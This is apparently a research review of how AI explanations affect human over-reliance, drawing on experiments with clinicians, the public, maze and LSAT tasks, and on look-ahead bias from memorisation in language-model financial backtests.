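Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow 3 more of every 100 right predictions and 7 more of every 100 wrong ones. The gain and the loss are both 2.1 percentage points, so they cancel out. If a data flaw then cuts the AI's accuracy to 50%, the same changes in behaviour produce a net loss of 2 points. These numbers are invented, but in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. They had not planned that comparison,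 so it needs repeating.

The experiment is evidence against the claim that eloquence causes over-reliance, because the most persuasive text did not increase it the most. Confident wording had little effect in the 2006 stock forecasts either. In both cases, people seem to have responded more to having a reason, or to what they thought of it, than to its style. A hospital that instructs its language model to write neutrally should therefore not expect over-reliance to disappear, because the neutral explanations increased reliance most clearly.

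Fluency could still matter, because nobody in the experiment read clumsy or confusing text. GPT-4o's neutral prose is already fluent, so the results show only that adding rhetoric to fluent prose had no clear effect. With 40 people for each combination of task and style, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

Length may matter more for language models' answers than it did for the stock forecasts. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect how confident the model was, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This adjustment would help less with a data flaw, since a model may be very confident about a forecast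 it has correctly worked out from a false reading.

General knowledge does not fully protect readers. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions. Arguments written by language models raised or lowered the ratings, depending on which side they took. The study measured ratings rather than actions, but the questions covered everyday matters on which people could have trusted their own judgement. Few readers of a mortality forecast have as much knowledge to check it against.

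### The persuasion paradox, revised

In April 2026, Ruth Cohen, Lu Feng and colleagues described a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations made people more confident but less able to recover from the AI's errors. In the revised version, published that November under the new title *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, they conclude that the effect of an explanation depends on the task.

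In one experiment, 100 university students worked on ten visual puzzles, finding the shape that completes a pattern. In another, 80 other students answered ten LSAT questions. In both experiments the AI was right about six of the ten, and students earned money for each correct answer.

Students did much better on the puzzles when they saw the AI's answer than when they worked alone, but adding a written explanation brought no significant benefit. Students who read explanations recovered from the AI's mistakes less often, though this difference was no longer statistically significant in the revised analysis. On the LSAT questions, explanations by a language model led to higher accuracy and better recovery from errors than explanations by experts or the AI's stated probabilities. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, so one of those results may be a copying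 error.

A smaller experiment with 27 students separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. The students solved a puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Where the AI was wrong, 34% of the students' answers were correct both before and after they saw the explanation, so any harm came from seeing the AI's answer. With so few participants, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the explanation in either direction.

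The students' own confidence better predicted what they did. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, and 36% of the time if they had been most confident. Neither self-doubt nor confidence is always a reliable guide to whether to switch. But a specialist might well resist a strange forecast that a newly qualified doctor accepted.

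Cohen and colleagues suggest that a puzzle's written explanation is hard to use because readers must translate the words back into shapes. An argument about an LSAT question is in words, like the question itself, so readers can compare the two line by line. They caution that the experiments also differed in AI model and explanation quality, so the form of the task may not be the reason.

Their LSAT result conflicts with an earlier one by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations increased reliance on wrong answers. This is possibly because Bansal's team deliberately wrote a good argument for every wrong answer, whereas a language model that reasons badly may leave a gap that a careful reader can find. If so, the advantage could shrink as language models get better at arguing.

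People make limited use of advice even on a task where everything they need is on the page. In an experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), people answered 36.0% of LSAT questions correctly alone and 46.1% after seeing a language model's advice. They would have scored 62.1% if they had always sided with whichever was right, their own answer or the model's, so they achieved about 39% of the possible gain.

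### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that people who follow wrong advice are often making a reasonable choice about effort. They weigh the effort of checking the advice against what they expect to gain from it, and accept the advice if checking takes too much effort. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier.

To test this, they had people find the true exit of a maze from four options, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's choice of exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it could catch the mistake.

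In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side. Following a coloured line through a maze that size is much easier than solving it alone. When the researchers instead wrote out the route in words ("left, up, right"), people over-relied about as much as those who saw no explanation. The written directions were complete, but checking them meant tracing them through the maze.

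In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer. A separate experiment varied the reward for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents, and people over-relied less when the reward was higher. Neither result fits well with the idea that explanations stop people from using their judgement. The written routes did not increase over-reliance, which is also evidence against a simple version of the competence account, although a list of directions is not really fluent prose.

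A small calculation shows how this account applies to forecasts. Let c be the time a check takes, p the chance that the forecast is seriously wrong and d the chance that the check reveals it. Then on average:

checking time per error found = c / (p × d)

Suppose a nurse believes that one risk score in 50 is seriously wrong, and that a one-minute check would reveal half of these errors. She would spend 100 minutes checking for every error she found, and might reasonably decide that her patients need the time more. If an explanation cut each check to six seconds, she would spend ten minutes per error found. If she knew that a data fault had made half of today's scores wrong, even one-minute checks would find an error every four minutes.

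But she acts on her estimate of p rather than its true value. An explanation that directs her to the reading behind the score can reduce c. One that merely sounds sensible can lower her estimate of p, making the check seem less worthwhile even though it takes no longer. This may be why explanations helped in the large mazes but increased reliance on wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. It also means that the persuasion account and the account based on checking effort are less opposed than they first appear.

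#### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make a similar argument using other people's experiments. They list 29 tests of AI explanations and ask whether people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In five tests, the explanation let people verify the answer, for instance by showing a passage from a trusted source that stated it. People and the AI together did better in all five. In the other 24, which included stock prices, lending and sepsis treatment, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. People and the AI together did better in only three, and it was unclear whether the explanation had contributed anything in those cases.

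This pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and the classification is not always obvious. They classed Bansal's LSAT arguments as not allowing it, yet Cohen and colleagues' students recovered best from errors on LSAT questions when they had written arguments to read. Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree, which makes their theory more believable but also harder to refute.

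The AI's mistakes in the mazes were easier to catch than data flaws are, because they were always visible on the maze in front of the reader. A data flaw is more like a wall missing from the printed maze. The highlighted route would cross no printed walls, so a careful person who traced it would become more certain of the wrong exit.

### Checking a forecast before the outcome is known

Readers can't use an explanation to verify that a patient will die or a borrower will default, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Fok and Weld point out that some outcomes also depend on chance, so even someone who understood the case perfectly couldn't predict them with certainty. If verification meant confirming the outcome, their theory would imply that explanations of forecasts are almost useless.

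Over-reliance is also hard to define. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications identical in every detail. The AI makes the same forecast for both, but one borrower defaults and the other repays. If researchers judge reliance by the outcome, a lender who followed both forecasts was right to do so once and wrong once, although the lender could not have told the two cases apart. They prefer to ask whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person knew at the time.

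By that standard, a doctor who follows a well-founded forecast of a 10% risk of death is not over-relying on it if the patient dies. She may be over-relying if the forecast was based on a mistyped blood pressure and she could have noticed the mistake, even if the forecast comes true. Most experiments on over-reliance can't distinguish these cases, because they record whether the answer was wrong but not whether its inputs were.

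Readers can sometimes check a forecast's inputs before its outcome is known. If an explanation reads "the risk is high because of a blood pressure of 80/50, entered by hand at 3:10", a doctor knows exactly what to compare with the monitor. "The risk is high because of signs of circulatory instability" is just as fluent and may be just as faithful, but she would have to find out which signs were meant before she could check them. Plain numbers with their times and sources are more useful for checking inputs than a well-told account of the illness.

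Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters little as long as people can verify the answer. In a maze, for example, people can check a route without knowing how the AI found it. The argument applies less well to forecasts, because a reader who can check only the inputs must know which ones the model used. If the hospital's explanation mentions fewer flu cases, a diligent manager might call the city's health department, confirm that flu is declining, and never learn about the missing ward.

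Checking one input also can't settle whether a forecast is right. A wrong blood pressure reading shows that the forecast lacks support, but the patient might still be in danger for other reasons. If the reading is correct, the other inputs could still be wrong. An explanation that names three inputs can lead readers to check those three, so a fault in a fourth may be harder to find than it would be without the explanation.

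How well the fourth premise holds therefore depends on the flaw as well as the time available. A doctor can compare one reading with a monitor in seconds. A manager can find out about a missing ward with a phone call, but only if something prompts them to ask. If a hospital's new monitors all read five points low, checking the monitor again won't reveal the error, so someone must measure the patient with a different device.

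High stakes should make people more willing to make such checks, as the larger rewards did in the maze experiment. A doctor has far more reason to care about a patient than an online volunteer has to care about 50 cents. But she has other patients, and she may have seen hundreds of sound forecasts for every faulty one. If each check takes the extra minute that participants in Kim and colleagues' study spent when they clicked on sources, checking 30 scores would take half an hour. Whether that is too long depends on what else she would do with the time.

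More time does not help people find flaws that no individual record contains. A doctor could confirm that a pneumonia patient really has asthma, that the age is correct and that every laboratory result belongs to the right person. Each successful check would give her more reason to trust a risk score that is low only because patients like this one usually go to intensive care.

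## Healthcare: what experiments with clinicians and patients show

In most experiments on how clinicians respond to AI, the clinicians make a diagnosis rather than a forecast. A mole, for example, is already cancerous or harmless when a doctor examines it, and she can compare the AI's reasons with the mole itself. When an AI forecasts whether a patient will die within 30 days, the doctor has no outcome to examine yet.

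The experiments still show how clinicians respond to advice that conflicts with their own judgement, and whether an explanation makes them more or less likely to keep a right answer. Clinicians would probably catch wrong forecasts less often than they caught wrong advice in these experiments, because a forecast gives them less to check. In nearly all of the experiments, the clinician could see correctly what the AI misjudged, so the results don't cover errors in a patient's record that mislead both the clinician and the AI.

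### Wrong advice without an explanation

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms for signs of breast cancer. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

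These figures do not include a score for the radiologists working alone, so they cannot show how much of the drop the advice caused. Sánchez (2026) reviewed this experiment and others like it in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concluded that they do not establish how much harm relying on AI causes or how long it lasts.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors notice a faulty forecasting system once they see what happens to their patients. In two online experiments with 223 physicians, each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as much less sensitive, in effect forecasting how well the drug would work, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned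 whether the patient recovered.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers counted the difference between the two recovery rates as the right answer.

| Drug | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Right answer |
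|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

After 60 outcomes, the physicians still believed that the drug worked better for patients with the favourable label. Those in the second experiment also believed that a useless drug worked. People often make that mistake when most patients recover anyway, so the AI may have contributed little to it. But the labels must have caused the gap of about 20 points between the two groups, because nothing else distinguished them.

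In the first experiment, the physicians' choices also made the labels look accurate. At the treatment rates in the table, about 65% of the patients with the favourable label would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others, because more of them received the drug. A physician who compared only these two rates would have thought the AI was right. To discover the fault, she had to compare recovery among treated patients, which was the same in both groups. Intensive care similarly masked the danger of asthma in the pneumonia model's training data.

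The physicians' views of the AI's reliability did not significantly affect how often they gave the drug, another sign that people's reliance on an AI doesn't always match their trust in it. No group in the experiments received labels from a human expert, so the results can't show that physicians deferred because an AI was involved. An earlier version with members of the public had similar results, and it did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI.

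Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following a classification may be sensible when a doctor knows nothing else about a disease. A doctor in a real hospital would know more about her patients, but she might wait weeks for each outcome instead of seconds, and many of her patients would also be receiving other treatments.

### Heat maps and feature attributions

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model has learned something wrong. They gave 457 clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure. Some of the AI advice came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose heart failure in anyone with a high body mass index.

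The clinicians were right about 73.0% of diagnoses on their own, and the biased advice lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model. These should have revealed the bias, because they highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis. With the heat maps, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over the advice alone was not statistically significant.

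In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with an AI's answer alone to 82.7% with an explanation as well. Accuracy improved for 34 of them and fell for 20. The average combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so it could rise even if the explanations made the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

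In Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors each read the records of ten past patients. They forecast whether immunotherapy would at least stop the cancer from growing and how long each patient would live. They then saw a model's forecasts with graphs of SHAP attributions, and could change their answers.

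With this help, the share of correct yes/no forecasts rose from 57% to 65%. But the treatment had held the cancer in check for 65 of the 100 patients, so a doctor who always answered yes would have been right 65% of the time. The doctors answered yes more often after seeing the model's forecasts, and they recognised 87% of the patients whom the treatment helped, up from 72%. Judging from the accuracy figures, they recognised only about a quarter of the patients whom it did not help, slightly fewer than before.

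The specialists followed the model's wrong forecasts 72.2% of the time and the other doctors 63.6%. With only 20 doctors, this difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that specialist knowledge protected the specialists. Survival was even harder to forecast. The doctors chose from five ranges and were right 16.5% of the time alone and 22.5% with the model's help, compared with 20% for a random choice.

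Every doctor saw the model's forecasts and the graphs together, so the experiment can't separate the explanation's effect from the forecast's. The graphs also contained no prose, so evidence on written explanations has to come from studies of diagnosis.

### Written explanations for the public and for doctors

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues compared written explanations with other kinds in two large experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one, 623 members of the public judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. An AI also gave an answer for each photograph and was right for 10 of the 12. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can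 process images.

The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their judgements without the AI.

| What came with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

These figures come from the preprint. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu puts the effects of written explanations in the published version at about 13 and 21 points. Adjusting for differences between participants reduced the extra loss from written explanations when the AI was wrong from 6.5 points to 4.8, which was still statistically significant (p = 0.035).

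Compared with the AI's answer alone, a written explanation raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, explanations improve people's overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so explanations made its users more accurate overall. If a fault halved the AI's accuracy, explanations would make them less accurate overall.

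The language model had to justify the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Uneven shape is a real warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles have it too. The explanations rarely contained invented features. More often, they described ambiguous features in a way that fitted the AI's answer, which a person without medical training would find hard to dispute. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone.

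People were also poor judges of the explanations' quality. Three dermatologists had rated each explanation for correctness and for how much it supported the diagnosis. When the AI was right, low-rated written explanations increased people's accuracy more than low-rated heat maps or similar images did. So people were willing to follow the AI even when the text gave them little good reason to.

#### Did expertise protect the doctors?

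In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians tried to name the skin disease in each of 12 images. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, with or without an explanation. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. Physicians can use an explanation to test a diagnosis they already have in mind, while members of the public use it to form one.

Experience may help, but this result is weak evidence that it does. The physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases without the AI, so wrong AI advice could not lower their accuracy much. If a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, she has deferred to it completely, but her accuracy stays the same. The 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that experience helps.

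In an earlier pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners assessed skin problems and then received information from a fictitious AI. When the information was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct treatment plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7. These results are very different from those of Xu and colleagues' experiment, but the general practitioners had diagnosed 73.6% of everyday cases correctly on their own, so their accuracy could fall much further than that of the physicians in that experiment.

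Written explanations were not especially useful to the physicians either. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with a written explanation and by 25.8 points with the AI's answer alone. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports for MIT that clinicians did best with the answer alone, but the difference in the preprint was well within the range of chance. The written explanations may still have helped by making confidence a better guide to accuracy. With them, the physicians who felt more confident were also more likely to be right, which was hardly the case when they worked alone.

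### When more detail helped

Radiologists did best with a detailed written explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

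Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list.

| Form of advice | How often the advice was right | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
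| First diagnosis on a list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges appear because the researchers separated cases where the explanation was correct from those where it contained errors.

Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice mistakes. It may have helped compared with a list of possible diagnoses, but radiologists who saw only a single diagnosis agreed with wrong advice about as rarely as those who read the reasoning. The advantage of the reasoning over a single diagnosis seems to have come from correct advice. Radiologists accepted correct advice a little more often, and they received more of it because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate.

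To remove the effect of better advice, the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three forms or wrong in all three. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in these cases, but the researchers point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where the form of the advice made the most difference. When they kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. Some of its benefit is probably real, but the 7.2 points overstate it.

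The lists are the more worrying result, because listing alternatives is a standard way to encourage doctors to keep an open mind, and here it seems to have had the opposite effect. Radiologists agreed with wrong advice much more often when it came as a list than when it came as a step-by-step explanation. Length does not explain the difference, since the lists averaged 209 words and the explanations 189. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities look like a complete set, so doctors stop considering anything else. The comparison is imperfect, because the first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases and the step-by-step diagnosis in only four. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistake without any advice.

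### Seeing the advice first

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The other half saw the AI's answer first, then reconsidered the case with it hidden. The two groups ended up about equally accurate.

The researchers also counted people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. When the AI's answer came first, the share of deferential people rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public, but this increase was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who received written explanations. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in the physicians' resistance to bad advice.

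This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The study divided its 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 percentage points represents only three or four people. The measure is also crude. Each physician saw only two or three cases where the AI was wrong, and a physician who misdiagnosed all of them would count as deferential even if she had ignored the AI.

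There is also a case for giving advice early, because doctors who have already made up their minds may resist good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software whose suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little benefit afterwards.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Citations might make an explanation safer by showing a doctor where to check it. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw an answer from CORA, a language model system that searches medical texts and cites passages from them. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

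The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When only the physician or only CORA was right, the physicians switched to CORA's right answers 64.3% of the time (their RAIR) and kept their own right answers 64.6% of the time (their RSR). But there was a large difference within these averages.

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Kept own right answer (RSR) |
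|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease or drug but lack the evidence needed to settle the question. They think such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

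The experiment does not prove that the citations caused the switching. The physicians rated the passages after they had seen CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have rated the passages more generously. The researchers did not randomly vary the citations, and no group saw CORA's answers without them. The sample was also small, so the RSR of 34.8% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

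It was reasonable for the physicians to rely on the citations, since CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases in the first row of the table. They would have done better by always accepting CORA's answers, which were right in 171 of the table's 219 cases, compared with 141 for the physicians' final answers.

Citations would probably be less helpful for catching a data flaw than for catching a bad argument. An explanation of a patient's risk score would normally cite the patient's record. If the record contained a mistyped blood pressure, a doctor who checked the citation would find that it matched the record and might feel surer of the score.

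### Training in AI literacy

Doctors who know that language models make mistakes may still follow their wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

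ChatGPT's errors still misled physicians after the course. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. By comparison, Skitka's short lesson on automation bias led students to follow about a third fewer wrong instructions. The trial also compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect the benefit of ChatGPT's correct suggestions rather than the harm from its errors.

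### Trials with little sign of harm

Experiments with planted errors show how clinicians respond to bad advice, but not how often bad advice misleads them in ordinary work. Some trials have tested AI systems without planted errors. In Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases twice, at least four weeks apart, once with AI and once without. They were right 91.7% of the time with AI and 83.2% without, and their median time per case was 18.3% lower with AI.

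The pathologists also agreed with one another much more often when they used the AI. Their higher accuracy suggests that they mostly agreed on the right answer, but agreement would also rise if they all accepted the same mistake. A hospital that relies on a second pathologist to catch errors should know whether both have seen the same AI advice.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot interviewed patients and wrote a report for the specialist, with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it.

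To check for copying, the researchers tested whether a computer could distinguish notes that specialists wrote after reading these reports from notes they wrote without them. It did little better than chance. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

This is good evidence that specialists did not paste in the chatbot's text or let it change their habits, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes. A specialist who accepts a wrong diagnosis can still write an ordinary-looking note about it. The researchers planted no errors, and the reports clearly disagreed with the specialists' notes in only about 3% to 6% of cases, so there were few chances to see how a specialist responds to bad advice. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, which is enough time to pick up a suggestion but hardly enough to check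 it.

Doctors can also rely on AI too little. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is about expertise. Experience helped radiologists resist wrong mammogram ratings but did not help lung cancer specialists resist wrong forecasts. Perhaps expertise protects a doctor only when it gives her a well-founded answer of her own. An experienced radiologist often knows what a mammogram shows, but nobody knows much about how long a particular patient with advanced lung cancer will live, and the specialists' own forecasts gave them little reason to overrule the model. If this is right, doctors who are good at rejecting a wrong diagnosis may be much worse at rejecting a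 wrong forecast.

Whether advice helps also depends on the AI's accuracy. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, when only the physician or only CORA had been right, the physician's final answer was right about 64% of the time, whichever had been right. CORA had been right in 78% of those cases and the physicians in 22%, so its advice helped them a great deal. If a fault in CORA's sources had left it right in only 30% of such cases, and the physicians had responded to it in the same way, they would still have been right about 64% of the time, but they would have been right 70% of the time without it.

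A trial of a good system and an experiment with planted errors can therefore both be correct. The trial measures the average effect in normal conditions, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy the system. The experiment is a better guide to what happens when a data feed fails.

The results also depend on how easily the reader can check the explanation. A radiologist can compare each step of GPT-4's reasoning with the scan. A member of the public who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border, but does not know how much irregularity is a concern, and so cannot use the image to test the explanation. Similarly, in the maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking easier.

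Doctors can check only part of the explanation for a forecast. A doctor can confirm that a blood test result in the explanation matches the patient's record, but she cannot confirm that the result makes the risk of kidney failure 30% rather than 15%. She would have to repeat the test to find out whether the laboratory mixed up two patients' samples.

The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues comes closest to testing whether an explanation would prompt a doctor to order a new test, but its explanations were heat maps and the fault was in the model rather than the data. Xu and colleagues tested written explanations, but the images being explained had no flaws. A direct test would swap one laboratory result in some of the records, show half of the doctors a written explanation that mentions the result, and count how many in each group order a new test.

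## Finance: forecasts, screening and memorised outcomes

An investor who doubts a forecasting system usually looks at its backtest, which measures how well the system would have forecast past markets. If the system is a language model, the backtest may be misleading, because the model's training data may include what happened. This flaw is called look-ahead bias, the use of information that did not exist on the date of the forecast. Leakage in a table of data has the same effect. An analyst can fix that leakage by deleting a column, but she can't delete what a language model learned in training.

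### How recall passes for a forecast

Suppose an analyst tests a model trained on text up to October 2023. She gives it a company's news from January 2022, with everything published later removed, and asks whether the shares will rise or fall in February. The model's training text included articles from March 2022 reporting that the shares fell, which made "fall" a more likely answer. The model answers "fall", and the analyst counts this as a correct forecast. When she later uses the model to forecast next month's shares, it loses this advantage because no such articles exist yet.

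The backtest alone can't show how much of the accuracy is real. Let m be the share of past cases in which the model recalls the outcome, and g its accuracy in the rest. Then:

accuracy in the backtest = m + (1 − m) × g

A model can score 64% by forecasting 64% of cases correctly without recalling any outcomes, by recalling 10% of outcomes and getting 60% of the others right, or by recalling 25% and getting 52% of the others right. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue more generally that, for periods covered by the training data, any output is consistent with both skill and memorisation. They conclude that nobody should trust language models' economic forecasts for those periods.

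This difference can determine whether an investor makes money. On one-dollar bets at even odds, a forecaster who is right 64% of the time gains an average of 28 cents a bet, and one who is right 52% of the time gains 4 cents. If each bet costs 5 cents to place, the second forecaster loses an average of 1 cent a bet.

### Testing for recall

One test for memorisation is to ask the model for a past figure, such as the closing level of a stock index on a given day. A skilled forecaster might come close but would rarely be exact. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, on data from December 1989 to February 2025. According to the investment research site CXO Advisory, the model accurately recalled economic variables, stock index levels, share prices and the dates of *Wall Street Journal* headlines from before October 2023. *Detecting Lookahead Bias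 in LLM Forecasts* (2025) summarises the result as showing that the model often reproduced the values essentially word for word.

A model that fails this test may still have look-ahead bias. It might be unable to recall a share's closing price but still associate the company with a collapse that year, which is enough to predict that the share will fall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore treat any recall they find as a minimum estimate of what a model has memorised.

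Official revisions can also help reveal memorisation. If a model's growth forecast matches the revised figure to the decimal, instead of the figure the statistics office first published, its training data probably included the revision.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested two popular remedies, and neither worked. When they instructed the model to use only information available at the time, it remained about as accurate as it was without that instruction. They also tried masking, which means hiding names and dates so that the model can't identify the case. Masking may fail because other details still identify it. For example, a report about "Company A", a Californian firm whose new phone has no headphone socket, could reveal both the company and the approximate date. An analyst could hide more details, but that would also remove information that an honest forecaster would use.

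Comparing accuracy before and after the training cutoff is more informative, because a model can't recall events that happened after its training ended. If accuracy drops from 64% to 52%, recall is an obvious possible explanation, but the later period may also have been harder to forecast. An analyst can estimate that effect by running a simple statistical formula over both periods. If the formula's accuracy drops from 55% to 53%, harder markets might explain two points of the language model's 12-point drop, and recall might explain the other ten.

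*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* proposes a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent power depends on memorisation. A test of this kind can take the form:

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × (forecast × memorisation)

Here "memorisation" is an estimate of how likely the model is to have seen the case in training. If c is clearly above zero, the forecasts work better on cases the model has probably seen. Checking c does not remove this bias, but it can help an investor avoid paying for it. A positive c can be hard to interpret, because newspapers write most about large companies, which may also be easier to forecast for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

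### Why clean tests are hard to run

According to *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), long backtests are systematically misleading, and the period since the cutoff is usually too short for reliable conclusions. This limits the obvious solution of testing only on events after the cutoff.

A rough calculation shows how short it is. Suppose a model can really tell whether a market will rise or fall 53% of the time, which could be worth a lot of money. With n independent forecasts, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 0.5/√n. For a lead of 3 percentage points over a coin toss to equal two standard errors:

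n = (2 × 0.5 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,100

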